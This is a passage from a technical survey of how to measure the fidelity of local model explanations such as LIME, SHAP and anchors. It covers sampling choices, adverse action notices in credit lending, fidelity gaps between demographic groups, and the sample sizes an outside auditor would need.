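| 2x − 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Wide, 2x | 1 | None |

The third line stays within the tolerance furthest from the input because its error at the input already equals the tolerance. Dhurandhar and colleagues found a similar trade-off between LIME and SHAP. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the input, but LIME's fidelity typically stayed above the threshold over a much larger box around it. For one home-equity applicant, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the input, but its box was larger than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity at the input was below the 0.75 threshold, so only SHAP had a box.

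These boxes shrink quickly as features are added, because the errors from all the features can add up at the corners. In one synthetic test, f is the sum of d features near the input and the surrogate understates every slope by a quarter. The largest box then has a half-width of 1/d, which is 0.1 for 10 features and 0.001 for 1,000.

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) relaxes the requirement. At least 99% of the box's volume must meet the tolerance, with 99% confidence, and each feature has its own upper and lower bound. A given box passes if 459 uniform random points all meet the tolerance, which is as simple as testing an anchor's precision. Finding the largest box is much harder, because the worst-case number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of features, from roughly 250 for 10 features to 155 million for 30. The paper's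 algorithm therefore looks for a large box, not necessarily the largest. If the bounds are narrow for a feature that the surrogate ignores, f depends on that feature after all.

### Realistic or synthetic samples

A ball or a box can consist mostly of inputs that never occur. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of deleting words from "The movie was bad" to get "movie bad". If f behaves oddly on such text, a surrogate may lose fidelity in ways that don't matter to anyone who uses f on real reviews.

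*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compares LIME's altered copies of 717 newsgroup posts with the nearest real posts in the training data. With 20 or more samples per post, a statistical test found a difference between the two sets for all 717 posts. f's outputs also differed for 72% of the posts with 20 samples, and for all but one with 100. Rahnama and Boström conclude that random perturbation is not a reliable way to generate data. But the test was almost bound to find a difference, because LIME's copies all share the words of one post, while the neighbours are different posts. The difference doesn't show that f malfunctions on the copies.

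Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence for images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the picture blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. LIME explanations made with eight different baseline colours agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations did. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the network's prediction no faster than removing random ones.

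A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, can skip missing patches instead of receiving black ones. LIME explanations of the transformer then clearly beat random ones in the same removal test. However, skipping patches requires access to the model's code. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

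The alternative is to draw samples that resemble real data. Suppose we keep some features of the input and replace the rest. Conditional sampling chooses replacements that occur in the data together with the values we kept, whereas interventional sampling chooses them regardless of those values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a long dispute between the two. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that conditional sampling confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that interventional sampling tests the model on inputs that never occur in the data, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

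When features are strongly correlated, realistic samples can almost completely hide that a surrogate uses the wrong feature. Suppose two features have normal noise of standard deviation 1 around equal starting values, with a correlation of 0.95 in the real data. If the model is f = 2x₁ and the surrogate is g = 2x₂, the surrogate's R² is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 on samples that keep this correlation and −1 on samples with independent noise.

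Suppose f = 2x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)². The squared term is tiny in real data because the two features rarely differ by much. The best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.995 on realistic samples but 0.33 on independent noise. The score on independent noise is low because it counts errors on inputs that users will hardly ever encounter.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the first effect with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values credited body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with the features the model used. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to check whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

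Realistic sampling also needs a model of the data, and the score then depends on that model. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) found that estimating the distribution worked reasonably well for a two-dimensional example. It used approximations for photographs, where the true distribution is usually unavailable. *LIME-LLM* uses a language model to write fluent variants of the text. If the language model rewrites other words to keep a sentence natural, those changes may also affect f's output, and a different language model could give a different score.

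Independent changes are usually better for debugging, because the aim is to find out what f computes. "Posting" and "Host", two of the words behind the "Atheism" prediction, occur together in message headers. A realistic sampler would tend to keep or drop both, so the surrogate could attribute the prediction to either one. Deleting them separately shows which one f uses. But the results of Jain and colleagues are a reason to remove features in more than one way, in case f is responding to the replacement. A second score on real neighbouring inputs then shows whether the behaviour matters in practice.

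### Telling an applicant what to change

Chen and colleagues also tested which kind of sampling helps loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten of the features with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional sampling.

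This result was guaranteed because, for a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to the average. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues more broadly that the conclusions drawn from this test reflect a prior preference for explaining the model over explaining the data. The test also allows changes that nobody can make, such as moving an applicant's age to the average.

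A more relevant distribution would contain only changes the applicant can make. Suppose a bank approves an applicant when x² is at least 2.25, so x must reach 1.5. The applicant is at x = 1 and can raise x by at most 1. We can score the surrogates on points spread evenly between 1 and 2, and fit a new line to that range.

| Surrogate | Class agreement | Advised value of x | f at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
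| Wide, 2x | 62.5% | 1.125 | 1.27 |
| Narrow, 2x − 0.99 | 88.0% | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| Fitted between 1 and 2, 3x − 2.17 | 97.2% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

The new line has a slope of 3, the average rate at which the output rises over the applicant's range. It agrees with f most often, but an applicant who followed advice based on it would narrowly miss approval. Anyone giving such advice should therefore also run f at the advised point, which takes a single call.

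With several features, the sampling distribution should reflect how an action changes them together. For example, changing jobs may raise an applicant's income but also resets their time with the current employer. Adding independent noise to each feature does not capture this connection. Conditional sampling may also get it wrong, because it is based on differences between people, and high earners may tend to have been in their jobs longer. A short list of feasible actions, with their effects on every feature, is more useful here than either method.

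### Stating the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to examine how to justify a measure of faithfulness. Like a fidelity score, each measure in their framework combines a distribution of test inputs, a rule for assessing each input and a rule for aggregating the results. But the assessment rule can reward any response that supports the explanation's claim, not only agreement between two outputs.

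Eight existing measures have been rebuilt in this form, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test a list of features that an explanation names as important. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the named features remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are removed, and a large drop is good. With both measures, the explanation determines the test inputs, so explanations that name different features are tested on different inputs.

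Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can contradict one another. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. To calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they use the two features with the highest attributions in each explanation.

| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
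|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation in the table scores best on each measure, so any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, because a higher output requires other features as well. The example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

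Shanklin and colleagues argue that this kind of disagreement is not measurement error. A list of features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which claim to test depends on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

#### What the setting settles

For adverse action notices, the rules settle some of these choices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its official interpretation *Interp 9*, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This seems to rule out conditional sampling, which can credit a feature the model never used. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A score for a notice should therefore measure whether the notice names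 the right few factors, and the exact size of each attribution matters less.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. The paper shows that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that maximizes a particular faithfulness measure. That measure is computed by replacing random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlating the resulting drop in score with the share of the notice's factors that were in the group.

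They argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval, since the notice has to give the reasons the applicant fell short of it. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

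The choice of comparison profile can change the stated reason. Suppose each percentage point of debt relative to income adds 0.1 to the risk score and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.4. An applicant has a debt ratio of 40% and six inquiries. Compared with a very strong profile of 20% and two inquiries, debt adds 2.0 to the applicant's score and inquiries add 1.6, so debt is the main reason. Compared with a barely approved profile of 40% and three inquiries, debt adds nothing and inquiries add 1.2.

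#### What it leaves open

The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 on their own, and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the two interacting factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

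This conflicts with one purpose of the notices. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* emphasises that applicants benefit from learning the specific reason, such as a recent change of job. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. A lender could compute both rankings and examine the cases where they differ. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment and aggregation rules to future work.

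### Learning about the data instead of the model

Some users want to use f only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated such a case with real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients. They generated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso to predict it. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional sampling spreads the credit to the others. This misrepresents which genes the model uses, but it helps users find the relevant genes because the others may include the true cause.

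A surrogate with high fidelity to f can also misrepresent the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs across the whole dataset. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, which is about as large as the network's 0.09 advantage in R² over the directly trained linear model.

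The drop to 0.67 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the test points, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A trained network's errors rarely contain so much linear structure, so part of the drop probably comes from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on this comparison, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%. In the middle range, the surrogate's RMSE on actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the top range it was 0.086 lower. Fidelity was therefore about the same in both ranges, even though the network predicted prices better than the surrogate in the middle range and worse in the top one. A user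 who wants to learn about house prices needs to compare the surrogate's predictions with actual prices, and with the predictions of a simple model trained directly on those prices.

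## Scoring many explanations and checking them from outside

A researcher comparing two explanation methods, or a regulator reviewing a lender's notices, may have fidelity scores for thousands of explanations. The usual summary is the mean, which can look good even when a minority of the explanations are very poor. The people who receive those explanations have no way of knowing that they are poor.

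### Means, thresholds and pooled scores

Suppose two explainers each explain 1,000 decisions. For every explanation, we draw points near the explained input and record how often f and g assign them different classes.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, best 900 explanations | 5% | 1% |
| Disagreement, worst 100 explanations | 5% | 41% |
| Mean disagreement | 5% | 5% |
| Explanations with at least 10% disagreement | 0% | 10% |

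Both explainers have a mean class agreement of 95%. Explainer B serves most people better, but one person in ten gets a surrogate that contradicts f at 41% of the nearby points.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, reject the mean for this reason. They treat an explanation of x as a surrogate gₓ together with a region Rₓ that contains x. Its local loss is the probability that f and gₓ disagree about a real data point from that region:

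L(x) = P over z drawn from the data [ gₓ(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in Rₓ ]

For an anchor, this is one minus the precision. The user then picks a threshold γ, and the explainer's overall score is the share of inputs whose local loss reaches it:

L_γ = P over x drawn from the data [ L(x) ≥ γ ]

With γ = 10%, explainer A scores 0% and explainer B scores 10%, so A looks better. With γ = 3%, A scores 100% and B still scores 10%, so the ranking reverses. It is safer to report the share at several thresholds, or to plot all the scores.

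Averaging R² has the opposite problem, because R² has no lower limit. If 99 surrogates score 0.995 and one scores −23.4, as the wide surrogate did on narrow noise, the mean drops to 0.75 while the median stays at 0.995.

Pooling the evaluation points of many explanations into a single R² is worse. For f(x) = x² with input noise of standard deviation 1, the surrogates fitted at x = 0 and x = 10 have R² scores of 0 and 0.995. Pooling their points gives an R² of 0.999, because the pooled variance includes the difference between the average outputs of f, which are 1 around x = 0 and 101 around x = 10. The pooled score can therefore be high when each surrogate has roughly the right average level but fails to follow f locally.

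### Gaps between demographic groups

The minority of cases that are explained badly may not be random. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity between groups on four tabular datasets: incomes of 48,842 people, bar exam results of 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients, and reoffending by 6,150 defendants. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, leaving out the person's sex or race. The table shows the gaps between groups in LIME's class agreement, in percentage points.

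| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression: worst group below average | Logistic regression: gap between groups | Neural network: worst group below average | Neural network: gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

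The large gaps all occur with the neural network, possibly because a linear surrogate suits a logistic regression better. The group with lower fidelity can be the larger one. With two groups, its distance from the average equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the data. On the income data, the distance is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other group makes up about a third of the people and the group with lower fidelity about two thirds.

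Balagopalan and colleagues scored each LIME surrogate only at the input it explained, so these gaps don't measure fidelity across a neighbourhood. Class agreement also depends on how many of a group's predictions lie near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every surrogate's output is 0.05 too low. If f gives 20% of a group a probability between 0.50 and 0.55, the surrogates disagree with f for that 20%. In a group with nobody in that range, there is no disagreement, even though the numerical errors are the same. Something similar may have happened on the income data, where the groups' average signed errors differed by only 0.8 percentage points.

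The effect of LIME's sampling noise also shows the limits of scoring at one point. As the noise's standard deviation varied from 0.001 to 20, fidelity gaps between groups persisted over a range of values but were small at both extremes. With very little noise, the samples are nearly identical to the input, so the surrogate is accurate there as long as f is stable. With a lot of noise, fidelity was close to 100% for all groups, because the kernel gives distant samples almost no weight and the surrogate only has to match f at the input. As in the GLIME experiments, such a surrogate may be nearly constant, so a gap of zero may mean only that all groups receive equally uninformative explanations.

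SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its values then add up to the prediction by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept fewer features. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the samples it had misclassified reduced the neural network's gaps on three of the four datasets, but didn't eliminate them.

Differences in signed error matter to anyone who uses surrogates to judge whether f treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups in the surrogates' average output equals the gap in f's average output plus the difference in average error. Suppose f approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the surrogates' outputs are on average 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, the surrogates' gap is 10 points instead of 20.

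The effect on individual decisions may be smaller. In a simulation of law-school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues assumed that when f is right, an officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% of the time with a poor one. With these figures, a 15-point drop in fidelity lowers the officer's accuracy by only about 0.4 points when f is right. The 92.8% figure comes from a study of beer reviews and the 90% figure is an assumption, so the real effect could be quite different.

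#### Later studies

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for similar gaps in text. They applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to four BERT-based models and GPT-2. Two of their datasets consist of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", so differences in subject matter can't cause a gap. They measured faithfulness with scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and found that all six methods could produce significant gender differences in it. The differences persisted when the models were trained only on balanced data.

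In one dataset, this design cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of class, because the task is to identify the gender, which puts male and female sentences in different classes. A method that explains one class better than the other would show a gender gap there, even if it had no particular difficulty with either gender.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) used simulations to study what causes gaps between groups. The gaps grew when the groups had different feature distributions, when the features related differently to the outcome in each group, and when the model lacked relevant features. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Better explainers may help in some settings. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found 19 group differences in how faithfully language models put SHAP values into words,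 but none in the two most faithful models.

Anyone who looks for the worst group also has to allow for chance. If a group has only 40 people in the test set and a true agreement of 80%, its measured agreement can easily be 12 points too high or too low. The lowest of several such scores tends to understate that group's true agreement.

### What an outside auditor can check

A bank's staff can run f on as many inputs as they like, but a consumer group usually can't. The group can still collect the decisions and explanations that n applicants received, then test each explanation on the other applicants who fall within its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how many applicants such an audit needs.

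The sample size an auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. The local mass of an explanation is the share of the data that falls in its region, which is a form of coverage. The locality λ of an explainer is the smallest local mass of any of its explanations. To estimate a local loss of 10% to within about five percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 140 people in the region. That takes a sample of about 14,000 applicants if the region holds 1% of them, and about 140 million if it holds one in a million.

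Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an audit of this kind can work. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes the explanations from one part, and checks them against the decisions in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of applicants is of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative tolerance around the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the reported share of bad explanations. With γ = 10%, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.05, explanations with a local loss between 5% and 15% may count either way, and the reported share may be off by a further five points. For 95% confidence and a locality of 1%, the full formula gives 4.2 million applicants. The proof uses cautious inequalities throughout, so a real audit would probably need far fewer.

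They also prove a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For every auditing method there is some f and some explainer for which the method has at least a one-in-three chance of failing if the number of applicants is no more than

1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1 − 8ε))

The bound holds for tolerances below 1/48 and a locality below ε₂². With both tolerances at 0.02, it is about 2,100 applicants for a locality of one in a million, and 4.8 million for one in ten billion. The number that provably suffices is far larger, about 4 × 10¹³ for a locality of one in a million at the same tolerances, with γ = 10% and 95% confidence. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so small regions are the reason an audit needs so many applicants.

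#### Why small samples can be useless

It may seem that an auditor could make up for having few people in each region by combining weak evidence from many regions. A simple case shows why this can fail. Suppose an explainer divides the applicants into many equally large boxes and gives everyone the explanation "f approves everyone in this box". Now consider two possible models:

- Under model 1, the explanation is wrong for 20% of people in half the boxes and for nobody in the other half.
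- Under model 2, it is wrong for 10% of people in every box.

If an explanation counts as bad when its error rate exceeds 15%, half the explanations are bad under model 1 and none are under model 2. But an auditor who sees one decision per box finds errors 10% of the time under both models, however many boxes there are. Seeing two decisions from the same box helps distinguish the models, because both decisions are errors 2% of the time under model 1 and 1% under model 2.

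The proof uses longer lists of error rates, chosen so that larger groups of decisions are useless too. With both tolerances at 0.02, fewer than 12 decisions from a box provide no information about which list the errors came from. Yet 50% of the boxes exceed the threshold under one list and 58% under the other. An auditor therefore needs at least 12 people in some box, which takes a large sample if every box is small.

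The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that each auditing method fails on some model, but not necessarily on the one a particular bank uses.

#### How small the regions are

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are often extremely small in high dimensions. Their example places the data on three concentric spheres, and f assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear surrogate on a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one in 20,000 for 10 features and one in a billion for 20.

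The example is rather artificial because its classes alternate over tiny distances. With 10 features and a middle sphere of radius 1, the outer sphere is less than three millionths further out. A smoother classifier could allow much larger regions. Anchors on tabular data are more encouraging, since those of Ribeiro and colleagues covered at least 1% of the rows on average. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a typical explanation's region to contain almost no other natural images.

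A provider can also shrink the regions deliberately. If a region contains only the explained input, a constant surrogate has a local loss of zero, and no other applicant's decision can contradict it. LIME doesn't normally specify a region, so an auditor would first have to demand one.

Locality is a pessimistic summary, since a single tiny region is enough to make it tiny. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer result for constant explanations such as anchors. It uses α, the size of the largest set of inputs in which no input lies in another's region. Inputs whose regions each hold at most a share λ of the data make up at most 2λα of the total. With α = 100, for example, at most 2% of people can have a region that holds 0.01% of the data or less. An auditor who only needs a low average error can accept mistakes on those few. But if there are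 many small, separate regions, α is large and auditing becomes difficult again.

#### Free access to the model

The lower bound assumes that the auditor sees predictions and explanations only at sampled inputs. It doesn't apply to an auditor who can query f freely, because they can create points inside any region, however rarely real applicants fall there. Testing 400 explanations at 140 points each takes 56,000 calls to f, whether the regions hold 1% of the data or a billionth of it.

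Such an auditor must still decide how to distribute the points within each region. Bressan and colleagues show that estimating the average label in each neighbourhood can be hard even for someone who knows f exactly, because the average depends on where the real data lie.

With free access, small samples can be enough in practice. Koriche and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples were enough to fit their five-feature explanations, although their theorem required around 10¹¹ for the income data. More samples didn't help, because the remaining error came from the surrogate being linear.

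Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can verify explanations in complex, high-dimensional settings. They also warn that a low local loss isn't enough reason to trust an explanation, since it can match f in its region and still mislead in other ways.

### What an explanation at one point implies about f nearby

An applicant who can't query f has only the decision and the explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a person can infer about f. It starts with the set of functions that f could be, given what the person already knows. Learning the output f(x) rules out the functions with a different output at x, and the explanation may rule out more.

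They call an explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set of functions, which measures how well functions from the set can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at n random points. If the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the original set could, the explanation has not narrowed down f's behaviour in this sense.

Suppose the explanation is the exact gradient of f at x, and the person knows only that f is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then never informative, for any such f and any number of points. One can bend any function with the right output at x so that it has the stated gradient there, changing it only within a tiny neighbourhood of x. With probability 1, none of the n points lies exactly at x, so the neighbourhood can be small enough to leave the function unchanged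 at all of them.

The running example shows how little the slope implies by itself. At x = 1, f(x) = x² has an output of 1 and a slope of 2. So does the function

h(x) = 1 + 0.02 · sin(100(x − 1))

But h stays between 0.98 and 1.02 everywhere, while x² reaches 4 at x = 2. The slope of h is never steeper than 2, so ruling out steep functions doesn't exclude it. One also has to limit how quickly the slope can change. The table shows what a person could conclude about the output at x = 1.1 under different assumptions about f between 0.5 and 1.5.

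| Assumption about f | Output at 1.1, given f(1) = 1 | Output at 1.1, given also a slope of 2 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable | Anything | Anything |
| Slope never steeper than 3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Also, slope changes by at most 200 per unit of x | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.76 to 1.30 |
| Also, slope changes by at most 2 per unit of x | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.19 to 1.21 |

Günther and colleagues prove the general version. Gradients are informative if f has bounded gradients that change at a limited rate, but bounded gradients alone don't suffice. Under their definition, an explanation is informative if it lowers the complexity at all, so the definition doesn't distinguish the last two rows, although the explanation is of little use in one and very useful in the other. They leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

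The provider can also supply the missing assumption with the explanation, by stating a radius around x and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient is then informative even if the person knows only that f has bounded gradients. But testing f at a finite number of points can't prove such a limit, because f could oscillate between them. The provider would have to derive the limit from the model's internal structure.

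Correctness at x is therefore not enough. The explanation "f(x) is 0.9" is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to the prediction.

Similar results hold for other methods. SHAP values aren't informative over decision trees of unlimited depth, and neither are anchors with a precision below 1. Both become informative if the depth is limited and n is large enough. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and positive coverage is informative even without a depth limit, because it fixes the class throughout a region.

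Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hard to justify for audits, regulation and high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer vouches that f is simple or that the explanation is stable. This conclusion follows if f could be any function in a very large set. But trained models may be more regular, and Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature.

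The result on anchors also shows how strict the criterion for informativeness is. An anchor with 95% precision isn't informative over trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any labels at n given points and still have the right precision overall. But someone who draws a new point at random from the anchor's region, using the distribution on which the precision was measured, can predict its class correctly 95% of the time, however irregular f is. Measuring fidelity on random points from a stated region supports the same kind of average prediction, without assuming that f is smooth.
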